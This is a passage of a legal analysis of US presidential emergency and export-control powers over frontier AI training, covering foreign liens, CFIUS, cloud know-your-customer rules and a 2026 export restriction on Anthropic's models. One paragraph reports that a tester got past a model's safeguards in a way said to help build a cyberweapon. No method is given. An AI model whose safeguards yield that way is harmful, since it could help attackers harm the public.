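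BRB would have excluded contingent liens. But a lien normally exists once the lender has provided the money and the borrower has pledged the asset. Only the right to seize the asset depends on a later default. Even before a default, the borrower usually cannot sell the asset free of the lien without the lender's consent, so the lender has a present right.

In a large syndicated loan, one American bank often holds the lien on behalf of dozens of lenders, so the lien documents may not list any foreign lender. Easterbrook's reasoning about trusts applies easily, because the American bank holds the security for the benefit of the others. If a Japanese bank has bought 5% of the loan, it has a beneficial interest in the collateral.

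Whether a foreign loan creates a foreign interest in data centres depends on the collateral. SoftBank borrowed $10 billion in August 2026 against its OpenAI shares. The lead lenders included the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui and an American arm of Mizuho, also a Japanese bank, according to 金融界's *软银(SFTBY.US)AI豪赌再加码！抵押OpenAI股份获百亿美元贷款* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. If SoftBank defaulted, the lenders could take the shares but would have no claim on OpenAI's data centres, so the loan creates no foreign interest in them.

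Unsecured loans, including most corporate bonds, give the lender a claim against the company but no right in any of its assets. Courts have treated this difference as important under IEEPA. After the United States froze Iraq's assets in 1990, the government argued that Iraq had an interest in a payment that an American machinery company had already received for an Iraqi order. A federal appeals court disagreed in *Centrifugal Casting Machine v. American Bank & Trust* (1992), reasoning that Iraq might be able to sue the company for breaking the contract, but that this did not give it an interest in the money. Judge Easterbrook cited the decision with approval because it examined the nature of the foreign interest.

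### Leases, convertible notes and stock options

A foreign owner of a leased building or chip has an interest in it under any interpretation of the term. When the owner is American, as Google, Amazon and Broadcom are, the government would have to look for a foreign lender with a lien on the equipment. Google's foreign shareholders would not help the government much, because their connection to the chips is even more remote than that of Anthropic's own shareholders to Anthropic's property.

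A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Amazon's $6.2 billion of notes in Anthropic convert into 1.84 billion shares, worth about $152.8 billion at the offering price. Amazon is American, but a foreign fund could hold similar notes in another developer. Unsecured notes would give the fund a claim against the company before conversion and shares afterwards, neither of which is a right in the chips. OFAC's definition includes "future or contingent" interests, but the fund's future interest would be in shares.

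Foreign employees' stock options are a weaker basis still for an order. An option lets an employee buy shares later at a fixed price, often only after staying for some years. IEEPA refers to foreign nationals rather than people living abroad, so a Canadian engineer in San Francisco counts. The engineer has an interest in the option and perhaps a future interest in the shares. If that amounted to an interest in everything the company owned, granting options to one Canadian employee would bring the whole business within the president's emergency power. Even Company B, which has only American owners, might then fall within that power if it gave options to foreign employees.

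### Which of Company A's assets have a foreign interest

Foreign funds own 15% of Company A's shares, and half of its chips are in a data centre that a foreign lender financed. Suppose a separate American company owns the building and rents it to Company A, and the lender has a mortgage on the building. The narrow reading requires a foreigner to have a present stake in the particular property, such as a lien. On the broad reading, an indirect financial benefit is enough. The table leaves aside Company A's foreign customers.

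| Property | Foreign link | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The funds' 15% of the shares | The funds own them | Yes | Yes |
| The financed data centre | The lender's mortgage | Yes | Yes |
| Company A's chips in that data centre | Shareholders, and possibly the lender | Only if the lender has a lien on them | Yes |
| Its chips elsewhere | Shareholders | No | Yes |
| The model weights | Shareholders | No, unless Company A has pledged them | Yes |
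| Its cash and American supply contracts | Shareholders | No, unless Company A has pledged them | Yes |

On the narrow reading, the mortgage gives the president the best way to reach the chips. The lender may have no rights in the chips, since they belong to the tenant, but Company A cannot run them there without using the building. An order restricting use of the building could therefore stop half of the company's computing, though the company might continue a slower or smaller run on the other half.

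A foreign loan of the same size could lead to a very different result if its collateral clause were broader. Lenders to young companies sometimes demand a lien on everything the borrower has or later acquires. If Company A had signed such an agreement with a foreign bank, the lien could cover all its chips and would attach to the partly trained weights as the company created them.

Under the broad reading, the answer is the same in every row because the shareholders benefit from everything the company owns. It would be the same if the foreign funds held 1% instead of 15%, which supports BRB's objection that such a reading has no obvious limit. Congress wrote a requirement about particular property, but under the broad reading a company would meet it by having any foreign investor at all.

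### Buying out the foreign holders

Company A could try to remove the foreign links before the president acted. It could buy back the funds' shares, and the data centre's owner could replace the foreign loan with one from an American bank. Past foreign interests do not count, so on the narrow reading Company A's ownership and financing would then give the president no more power over its chips than he has over Company B's. On the broad reading, the president could still rely on Company A's foreign customers.

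A buyout would be harder after an order. The funds' shares and the lender's mortgage are foreign property, so the president could forbid their sale or release without a licence. The company could ask OFAC for a licence, but an administration relying on the mortgage to halt a training run would have little reason to grant one.

A publicly traded company can hardly remove every foreign shareholder. If Anthropic persuaded one foreign fund to sell, another foreign investor could buy the same shares the next morning. Anthropic could replace a foreign secured lender much more easily, especially since it has so much cash. If the narrow reading is right, only the lender matters, and the richest developers would find it easiest to put their chips outside the president's authority under IEEPA.

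### Review by the Committee on Foreign Investment

Separately from IEEPA, the government can review foreign investments in American companies for risks to national security. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, conducts these reviews and can impose conditions on a deal. The president can block a deal or order the investor to sell, even years after the deal closed.

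Congress gave the president this power in 1988, after the Japanese company Fujitsu had tried to buy Fairchild, an American chip maker. Before then, a president who wanted to stop a foreign takeover on security grounds had to use IEEPA, which meant declaring a national emergency over an investor possibly from a friendly country. The 1988 law requires no emergency, but the president must find credible evidence that the foreign investor might use its position to harm national security. Because the danger has to come from the investor, a Singaporean fund with no access to a model and no wish to misuse it would not satisfy this test, however dangerous the model was.

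The usual remedy also removes the investor but leaves the business running. In 2019 CFIUS pressed the Chinese company Kunlun to sell the American dating app Grindr because of concerns about users' personal data. Kunlun sold it in 2020, and Grindr kept operating under American owners. If the president ordered the foreign funds to sell their shares in Company A, the company could likewise continue training. The sale would also remove one of the foreign interests the government might have cited for an IEEPA order.

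CFIUS can sometimes influence how a company operates. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the security agreement gave the American government a "golden share" with a veto over some plant closures and over moving the headquarters. In principle, the committee could ask for safety conditions at an AI company that a foreign buyer wanted to acquire. But the conditions must address a risk arising from the deal, and the parties can usually avoid them by abandoning the deal. A developer with no foreign investor seeking approval would have no conditions to negotiate.

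CFIUS review and IEEPA also treat shares and loans in nearly opposite ways. CFIUS reviews share purchases that give a foreigner control. Since 2018 it has also covered smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, if the investor gets a board seat, access to confidential technical information or a say in important decisions. Under its regulations, an ordinary loan is not reviewable by itself, even if it is secured by the borrower's assets. Under IEEPA, a secured loan is the strongest foreign link to a company's equipment, and a small shareholding is among the weakest.

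A developer could argue from this that Congress has already decided how much foreign ownership justifies intervention. The detailed conditions for small stakes would matter much less if any foreign shareholder gave the president emergency power over everything a company owned. The CFIUS statute weakens this argument by expressly leaving the president's authority under IEEPA unaffected. A court would still have a reason to doubt this broad reading of IEEPA, because it would give the president far more power over a company with a passive foreign investor than Congress gave him in the law on foreign investment.

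Some ways of obtaining technology also fall outside both powers. Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, points out that investment controls depend on a transaction, and that people can use open-source AI software without one. A foreign state that downloads a published model acquires no shares and lends no money, so CFIUS has nothing to review. It also gains no interest in the developer's chips.

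## Foreign customers of cloud computing and AI services

Company A earns 30% of its revenue abroad, and how much its foreign customers would help a president use IEEPA to halt its training depends on what they buy. Some foreign companies rent American chips to train their own models, while others pay to use models that American companies have already trained. Presidents have invoked IEEPA to regulate chip rentals, although the most important rules seem never to have taken effect. The government's largest intervention against foreign users of trained models came in June 2026 and relied on export-control law. It also cut off American users but left the developer free to train its next model.

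### Foreign developers who rent American chips

The United States began restricting sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in 2022. But a Chinese developer could still open an account with an American cloud company, rent several thousand chips in Virginia, train a model on them and download the weights. In this business, called "infrastructure as a service", the provider supplies computing, storage and networking, and the customer decides what to run.

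A president could use IEEPA to stop a foreign developer's training run on rented computers in the United States, because the developer has an interest in the rental contract, the data it uploads and the resulting weights. If the developer works for a hostile government, the threat also comes from abroad.

President Trump took the first step on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, by signing Executive Order 13984. The order relied on the 2015 emergency over foreign cyberattacks and had nothing to do with AI. Foreign hackers were renting American servers under false names and abandoning them before investigators could trace them. The order told the Commerce Department to propose a know-your-customer rule that would make cloud companies verify and record the identity of foreigners who opened accounts. It also told Commerce to propose a way to ban or restrict accounts, either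 for a foreign customer who misused them or for a whole country where misuse was common.

President Biden extended this to AI in October 2023. Section 4.2(c) of Executive Order 14110 told Commerce to require a report whenever a foreign person used an American cloud service to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce chose its own technical test, the order covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, on a cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days. Real clusters run well below full speed, so they would take longer.

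On 29 January 2024, Commerce proposed one rule to carry out both orders. As Bullock explains, it would have required each provider to check foreign customers through a "Customer Identification Program" and to make its foreign resellers run the same checks. A provider would have had fifteen days to report a foreign customer's training run, stating who the customer was, how much computing the run would use, and when it would start and finish.

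| Measure | Who would have to act | What they would have to do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (2021) | American cloud providers | Identify foreign account holders and obey any ban on particular customers or countries | Survived the 2025 revocation of Biden's order, but needs a final rule to bind providers |
| Executive Order 14110, section 4.2(c) (2023) | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Report foreign customers who train large models | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
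| Commerce's proposed rule (2024) | The same companies | Follow detailed procedures for both duties | Not final when Biden left office, and apparently still only a proposal |

President Trump withdrew the instruction to collect reports on training when he revoked Biden's order. The cyber emergency remained, so a later president could reissue the instruction in a new order. No court has ruled on whether IEEPA authorizes such reports. A cloud company might object that it can identify its foreign customers only by checking every customer, including Americans whose accounts involve no foreign interest.

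Biden's order also required American developers of very large models, such as Company B, to report on their training and safety tests. His administration relied on the Defense Production Act for that requirement and used IEEPA only for the rules on foreign customers of cloud companies. Bullock found that the IEEPA part of the order caused much less controversy. The choice of statutes has no legal force, but it suggests that the administration considered IEEPA better suited to foreign customers than to domestic developers.

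### Contracts as a foreign interest under Executive Order 13873

Executive Order 13873, the 2019 order on technology suppliers, lets Commerce prohibit an American from buying, installing or using a technology if a foreigner has an interest in property involved in the transaction. A contract can meet this foreign-interest requirement, because the order includes "an interest in a contract for the provision of the technology or service", and Commerce's rules use the same words. Commerce therefore does not have to show that the foreign supplier still owns a router or a program after selling it.

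In June 2024, Commerce used these rules to ban the Russian company Kaspersky and its American subsidiary from selling antivirus software in the United States. The ban also barred them from updating copies that Americans already had, starting on 29 September 2024. The customers' computers were American property, but antivirus software needs constant updates, and the contracts to supply those updates gave the Russian company a continuing interest.

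The same reasoning applies to customers, since they are also parties to contracts. If a French hospital subscribes to Company A's model, it has an interest in the subscription. OFAC's definition of property includes contracts of every kind, and even the narrow reading of "interest" should cover a party's rights under its own contract. An order about the subscription itself would therefore easily meet the foreign-interest requirement.

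But Commerce could not use its existing rules against the hospital's subscription, because they apply only when the supplier is owned by, controlled by or subject to the jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China, Russia and Iran. Under these rules, Commerce could stop Company A from renting computing from the Chinese company Alibaba, but not from selling Alibaba a subscription. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the same point, noting that the 2019 order was designed for imports, not exports.

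OFAC's sanctions on Russia are a closer precedent for cutting off foreign users. Since September 2024 they have barred Americans from supplying people in Russia with cloud-based services for certain business and design software. A president could add AI models to a similar list. The ban covers customers in one hostile country, and the American companies that make the software can still develop it and sell it elsewhere.

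### The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips

By late 2026 the government was using export controls to deal with rented computing. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule on 19 November that took effect the same day. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the centre will supply a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies to companies whose parent company is headquartered in one of these places. BIS exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

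The threshold is low by the standards of frontier AI. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure BIS uses to compare chips, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design. Data centres that operate as a single network count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. Operators already serving Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence.

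The rule changes a policy dating from 2009, when BIS concluded that supplying computing power over the internet was not subject to export controls. BIS repeated that view in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the new rule as narrowing that position without fully abandoning it. BIS still regulates the export of chips, not their rental as such, but it can now refuse a licence to ship a chip to Malaysia, for example, because of who will use it remotely.

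This approach leaves a gap inside the United States. The new rule does not apply when a Chinese company rents a chip in a Texas data centre, because the chip never leaves the country. Other export controls forbid Americans from supporting some activities, such as the work of certain foreign military intelligence services, but they do not cover every Chinese developer. The 2024 proposal under IEEPA would at least have required the Texas provider to report the training run.

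The new rule almost certainly rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The rule amends the Export Administration Regulations, and another rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the same month, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), cites the 2018 act as the legal basis for the bureau's principal powers. Several parts of the regulations still list IEEPA among their authorities because emergency orders once kept the regulations in force. But the 2018 act lets BIS license exports without an emergency or a foreign interest in the goods, so the government had little reason to use IEEPA. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), nonetheless credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule.

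A January 2026 Bureau of Industry and Security rule on chip exports also requires know-your-customer checks. The buyer must screen remote users, and the licence applicant must list those in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. These conditions apply to exported chips, so Company B, which keeps all its chips in the United States, would not need to meet them.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

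On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, but not permanent residents.

Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign. A billing address can show where a customer lives but not their citizenship, so a Canadian student in Boston looks the same as an American one. Every answer to an unidentified user might have been an unlicensed export, and a wilful violation of export-control law can bring up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as under IEEPA. Within hours, the company switched off both models for everyone.

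The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's version, as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon operable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. According to Anthropic, a tester had found a narrow way around the safeguards and used it to uncover a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find.

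Another report suggested that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Hoefer (2026) cautions in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that this report had a single source, and that Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter. The difference affects the legal case because a foreign group's access to Mythos would be a foreign threat in the ordinary sense, while a flaw in Fable's safeguards would help criminals everywhere, including American ones.

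### The legal basis and its critics

BIS can quickly impose export controls on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for a particular export and takes effect without public notice. In August 2022 BIS used such a letter to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China and Russia. The Anthropic letter was secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two powers. One, from the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter did not rely on IEEPA.

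The regulation fits the letter badly because it concerns particular countries, while the letter covered every foreigner. A Norwegian customer faced the same restriction as a Chinese intelligence officer. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served. Mayer Brown is somewhat more sympathetic and accepts that public reports about the models' hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for fearing that foreign intelligence services would use them. That would support restrictions on China or Russia much better than a worldwide restriction.

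A more basic problem is that using a model may not involve an export at all. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country only if the technology is "released" to them. A Fable user receives answers to questions but never sees the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. As Harvard Law Review points out, BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

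The government could reply that users can still copy a model's abilities from its answers, through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to working backwards from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, to the original source code. Engineers can sometimes do this, though it is slow and difficult, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is good but not perfect, since distillation may be considerably easier than reconstructing a large program.

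Rozenshtein suggests another theory for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. This theory avoids the argument about release because the user receives the answer. But most of Fable's answers are unrelated to weapons. A ban on all foreign access would make sense under this theory only if Anthropic could not filter out the dangerous answers, and the two sides disputed whether it could.

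Congress may also have doubted that BIS had this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that existing law does not go that far. The bill is useful evidence for a challenger, but it is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power an agency arguably already has.

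Other critics objected to how the government had acted. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argues that the order was unprecedented in breadth and gave no reason for singling out one developer. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon's designation of it as a supply-chain risk, so some observers suspected retaliation. Hoefer worried that a series of letters like this one could become a general policy without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation.

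The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) took the argument further. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models, but ten days later Commerce imposed a licence requirement on two of them. On 26 June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It had received no formal order, but it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The government approved a broad launch in July. The center accepted that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, and it wanted Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to court review.

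### Whether IEEPA would have worked better

Harvard Law Review concluded that the government's use of IEEPA would have been "even shakier". It gave three reasons, some stronger than others.

IEEPA exempts informational materials, and the export-control statute has no exact equivalent. Fable's answers are mostly text, so the exemption is a serious obstacle to an IEEPA order against foreign users. Executive Order 13873 deals with imports from foreign adversaries, but a president could sign a new order under a different emergency, as President Trump did in 2021 when he extended the cyber emergency to cloud accounts. OFAC has no direct counterpart to the "is informed" letter, but this seems a minor difficulty because an IEEPA order can take effect just as quickly.

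In other respects, IEEPA fits foreign users better than export-control law does. An IEEPA order could prohibit performing a contract in which a foreigner has an interest, whether or not a conversation with a model counted as an export or the technology had been "released". It would also cover the Canadian student in Boston without treating an answer sent to her as a shipment to Canada. If a court held that the informational-materials exemption did not protect access to a model, IEEPA might well be the stronger legal basis.

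### The Legion lawsuit and the end of the restriction

Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada and had built its legal software on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the court to vacate the order. According to Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic’s Top-Line AI Restored* (2026), the company also wanted access to the model restored while the case continued, because losing it threatened to destroy its business.

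MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding its authority under laws including IEEPA and the Export Control Reform Act. Commerce had not cited IEEPA, but Legion had reason to address it in advance because the government might have offered it as an alternative basis for the order. Legion also argued in its complaint that the models and their answers were informational materials.

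Legion based its complaint partly on a contractual right to use Fable 5. The Next Web calls the company American, but Mealey's calls it Canadian. If Legion is Canadian and its right is enforceable, that right would be the kind of contractual interest that section 1702 of IEEPA requires, and it could give the president power over Legion's access to the model.

There has been no reported ruling in the case. The government began to relax the restriction three days after Legion sued. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said that the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt anyone from the requirement for Fable 5, but by November 2026 Anthropic was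 offering the public a later version, Fable 5.2.

The episode shows that an order about foreigners can shut down a service for Americans. This happened because Anthropic could not identify its foreign users. A company that had already verified every customer's nationality could have cut off only the foreign users. Know-your-customer rules would therefore make such orders less disruptive for Americans, and less useful to a president who hoped to shut down a whole service by banning its foreign users.

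Training was different because it does not require users. Anthropic kept its chips and weights, and the letter did not forbid it to train a successor. Some of the chips that had been serving customers may have become available for training.

The restriction on Anthropic's foreign employees came closest to affecting development. Rozenshtein noted that it could keep some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards from working on the models. Export-control law supports this restriction better than one on customers, because an employee who handles the weights receives the technology itself, while a customer receives only answers. A long restriction could slow a laboratory that depended on foreign specialists, but its American staff could continue the training run without them.

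### Company A's foreign revenue

Suppose Company A earns $10 billion a year, including $3 billion from foreign customers. A president who declared a suitable emergency could use IEEPA to forbid the company from serving those customers, except where the informational-materials exemption applies. The company would then lose the $3 billion. If it could not identify which customers were foreign, it might have to suspend the whole service for a time, as Anthropic did, and lose American revenue too.

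Either loss might delay the next data centre, but it would be much less likely to stop a run already under way, because Company A would still have its chips, electricity contract and American staff. A developer that paid its monthly computing bills out of current revenue would be more vulnerable than one with a large cash reserve. But a president who wanted to stop a dangerous run within days could not count on the company running out of money in time.

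The president would therefore want to argue that the foreign customers have an interest in the training run itself. This argument is weak for ordinary subscribers, who have a right to use a service and perhaps a prepaid balance, but no right to any particular chip or to a copy of the weights. Once customers have paid their bills, the money belongs to Company A. The appeals court in *Centrifugal Casting Machine* reached the same conclusion about Iraq's payment for machinery. Chips that Company A buys with that money are even further removed from the customers.

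The 30% figure matters financially but has little legal significance. If foreign customers provided 60% of Company A's revenue, the president could disrupt more of its business, but each customer would still have an interest only in its own contract. On the broad reading of IEEPA, however, a single foreign subscriber who benefited from the company's work might be enough to satisfy the foreign-interest requirement. That subscriber is like the foreigner in BRB's example who often shops on Amazon.

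Some customers do have a stake in training, depending on what they have bought.

| Foreign customer | Property in which it has an interest | Training that an order could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber to a finished model | Its subscription and any prepaid balance | None |
| Company paying for a specially adapted version | Its contract and data, and perhaps the adapted weights | The adaptation |
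| Sponsor that will receive a new model | Its contract and its right to the future weights | Probably the sponsored run |
| Developer renting Company A's chips | Its rental contract, data and weights | The renter's own run |

The sponsor is the most interesting case because an American company would do the training. If a Gulf government paid Company A to build a model and hand over the weights, the training run would carry out a contract with a foreign state. That government would have an interest in both the contract and the model, even on a fairly narrow reading of "interest." Company A could try to remove that interest by cancelling the contract and finishing the model for itself, but the president could forbid it to use anything the sponsor already had a right to, including the partly trained weights.

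Advance sales are harder to classify. Suppose a Japanese telephone company pays now for access to Company A's next model, which is still in training. A government lawyer could call the training part of performing that contract, citing OFAC's inclusion of "future or contingent" interests. But the telephone company has bought access to the model, not its weights, and Company A would train the model even without this order. The president could forbid Company A to provide the access once the model was ready. But a ban on training the model would also affect every American who was going to use it, and it is doubtful that one foreign advance order could justify that.

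Foreign revenue might be more useful as leverage. A president could forbid Company A to serve foreign customers without a licence, and grant the licence only if the company let the government test its next model before training ended. This would extend Bullock's suggestion that American developers might have to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. The condition would be easiest to defend if the tests concerned what foreign customers could do with the model. A demand that Company A stop all large training runs, including those for models it would sell only in the United States, would look much more like domestic regulation.

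Company A might accept the tests to keep $3 billion a year in foreign sales. It could also refuse, give up its foreign customers and continue the training run for the American market, and it might well do so if it expected the model to earn far more than $3 billion. Company B has no foreign sales to protect, so the offer of a licence would give it no reason to change its plans.

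## What an order could forbid once a foreign link exists

If a president has declared an emergency over a threat that clearly comes from abroad, and foreigners have an interest in some of Company A's property, the president has power over that property. How much training would stop depends on what the order forbids.

| Design | What Company A could not do | How it could escape | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
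| Ban on dealings in foreign-linked property | Use the foreign-financed data centre or serve foreign customers | Train on its other chips | Has no such property |
| Licence with safety conditions | Sell or borrow abroad without meeting the conditions | Give up foreign sales and borrow at home | Needs no licence |
| Designation | Almost anything, including paying for electricity | Persuade OFAC or a court to lift it | Has no foreign-linked property to freeze |

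### A ban on foreign-linked property

On the narrow reading of "interest", a president could order the data centre that holds half of Company A's chips to close, because a foreign lender has a mortgage on it. The order could also freeze the foreign funds' shares and forbid service to foreign customers, but only the closure would affect the training run directly.

Suppose the run needs 90 days on all of Company A's chips and the order arrives after 30. If speed is proportional to the number of chips, the remaining 60 days of work would take 120 days on the other half. The run would finish on day 150 instead of day 90.

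Company A could shorten that delay by renting chips from an American cloud provider. It also owns the idle chips, so it could ask for permission to move them to another building. If it kept copies of the partly trained model elsewhere, it would lose little of its progress. A president who feared the finished model would have delayed it by two months at most.

A broader ban could cover every chip the company owns, on the basis that the foreign funds hold 15% of its shares. This would stop the training run, but only if a court accepted that shareholders have an interest in the company's equipment.

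If the declared threat is the theft of model weights, a court would want to know how a Japanese bank's mortgage on the building relates to that threat. The bank is not trying to steal the weights, so closing the building would look like a way to target the tenant. The order would be easier to defend if the lender were connected to the thieves, but then the company could solve the problem by finding another lender.

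### A licence with safety conditions

A president could make safety tests a condition of foreign finance as well as foreign sales. Company A might have to let outside experts test its partly trained models before it could draw on a foreign loan, and to pause training if the experts found a specified ability.

This is the only one of the three designs that could change how a company trains without shutting anything down. It is also the easiest to avoid. Suppose Company A has a $5 billion foreign loan, and an American lender would charge one percentage point more. Replacing the loan would cost $50 million a year, or 0.5 per cent of its $10 billion revenue. Giving up foreign sales would cost far more. The government would have more leverage if it first barred the company from repaying the foreign loan without a licence, because the company could not then switch lenders on its own.

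It would also be hard to justify making Company A pause work on a model it will sell only to Americans merely because the company wants a foreign loan. Company B would need a licence only if it decided to expand abroad.

### Designating the company

Designation would stop the whole run. OFAC could also stop it before completing a designation, because IEEPA has let the government block property during an investigation since 2001. *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner*, a 2009 decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, concerned a Toledo charity with about $1 million in the bank. OFAC froze the charity's property in February 2006 while it investigated suspected support for Hamas. When the court ruled three and a half years later, OFAC had still not designated the charity, but the judge wrote that the agency had "effectively shut KindHearts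 down".

For more than two years, OFAC did not let the charity pay lawyers from its own funds. It then let the charity pay up to two lawyers $7,000 each for the trial stage. OFAC also treated documents held by former employees as blocked property, which nobody could use without a licence.

Under a similar block, Company A could not spend its money, even if it had billions of dollars in the bank. Its electricity supplier would have to cut it off, its staff could not work for it, and its cloud providers could not rent it chips. Casey and colleagues quote a federal appeals court, which said in a case about another charity, Al Haramain, that designation "completely shutters all domestic operations of an entity". OFAC could license guards and maintenance workers to look after the idle chips.

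Company A might not be able to end the freeze by repaying its foreign lender. If the government had designated the company because of its research, the company would have to persuade OFAC that the reason no longer applied, or win in court. It might offer to abandon the model, much as Oleg Deripaska gave up control of Rusal's parent company to free the business from sanctions.

Its best legal argument would be that designation is not a separate power, since Section 1702 does not mention it. When OFAC designates someone, it uses the president's ordinary power over property in which a foreigner has an interest. Casey and colleagues write that this power allows the president to block all the assets of a US citizen. Presidents have done so, but the Americans whose assets they blocked had alleged ties to a foreign target.

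President Bush's terrorism order of 2001 covered people who acted for designated terrorists, were under their control, or gave them money, technology or other support. In 1995 the Treasury designated Muhammad Salah, an American citizen from the Chicago area, over his alleged work for Hamas. He needed permission to pay ordinary living expenses until the government lifted the designation in 2012. In his case, as in those of Global Relief and Holy Land, the foreign group was both the threat and the reason for finding a foreign interest in the American's property.

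An American company designated for its own research would have no such foreign partner. Company A's shareholders and lender are foreign, but nobody accuses them of wrongdoing, and the company isn't doing its research for them. The president would have to create a new category, such as companies that train models above a certain size, and argue that a passive investment made all of a company's property subject to a foreign interest. That would go well beyond the charity cases. Courts have also objected to loose criteria for designation. In 2006 a federal court in California struck down a provision covering anyone "otherwise associated" with terrorists, and the Treasury then defined the phrase more narrowly.

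However, the government could designate Company A if it had knowingly supplied its weights to a sanctioned foreign military laboratory, as it has designated other Americans for supporting foreign groups. It could also designate Company B if that company had secretly done the same, but Company B would then have a foreign link.

As described, Company B has no property that OFAC could lawfully freeze. OFAC could still add Company B to the sanctions list, and banks and suppliers would probably stop dealing with it at once, since they screen customers against the list and face heavy penalties for a mistake. Even an unlawful designation might interrupt the company's training until a judge intervened. A judge can intervene quickly, as in 2020, when TikTok obtained its first court order against an IEEPA ban nine days after suing.

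### The informational-materials exemption

TikTok won because of the informational-materials exemption in section 1702(b)(3). Under it, the president may not "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly," the import or export of "any information or informational materials". The exemption applies "whether commercial or otherwise, regardless of format or medium of transmission". Its examples include publications, films, artworks, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds, and the list is expressly non-exhaustive.

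Congress added the exemption for informational materials in 1988, through an amendment named after Representative Howard Berman. Customs officers had been seizing magazines and books from countries under embargo, and the Treasury had restricted how Americans could pay for informational materials from Cuba. Berman's amendment protected this trade, but the government read it narrowly. In 1994 the Free Trade in Ideas Act added newer media and the words about format and transmission. In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania quoted the Act's conference report, in which Congress explained that it had chosen the words "directly or indirectly" to give the exemption "a broad scope".

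According to Casey and colleagues, the exemption does not protect exports that the government controls for national security, or for foreign-policy reasons related to weapons proliferation or terrorism. It also does not protect acts that the Espionage Act forbids. The export-control exception refers to a statute that Congress mostly repealed in 2018, so a court would have to decide whether the exception covers controls under the replacement statute.

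### How the exemption stopped the TikTok ban

On 6 August 2020, President Trump used the technology-supplier emergency against TikTok, a video app with more than 100 million American users, and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance. The Commerce Department then barred American companies from distributing the app through app stores, hosting it, speeding up its delivery, connecting it to the internet or using its code in other software. Commerce stressed that the bans covered transactions between businesses and did not apply to users' own messages and videos.

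In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the app-store ban on 27 September, hours before it would have taken effect. He found that the prohibitions were meant to reduce the number of American users to zero and would do so, and that they therefore at least indirectly regulated the videos that users exchanged across borders. He added that the word "commercial" in IEEPA's exemption for informational materials would have no purpose if the president could avoid the exemption by regulating only business dealings.

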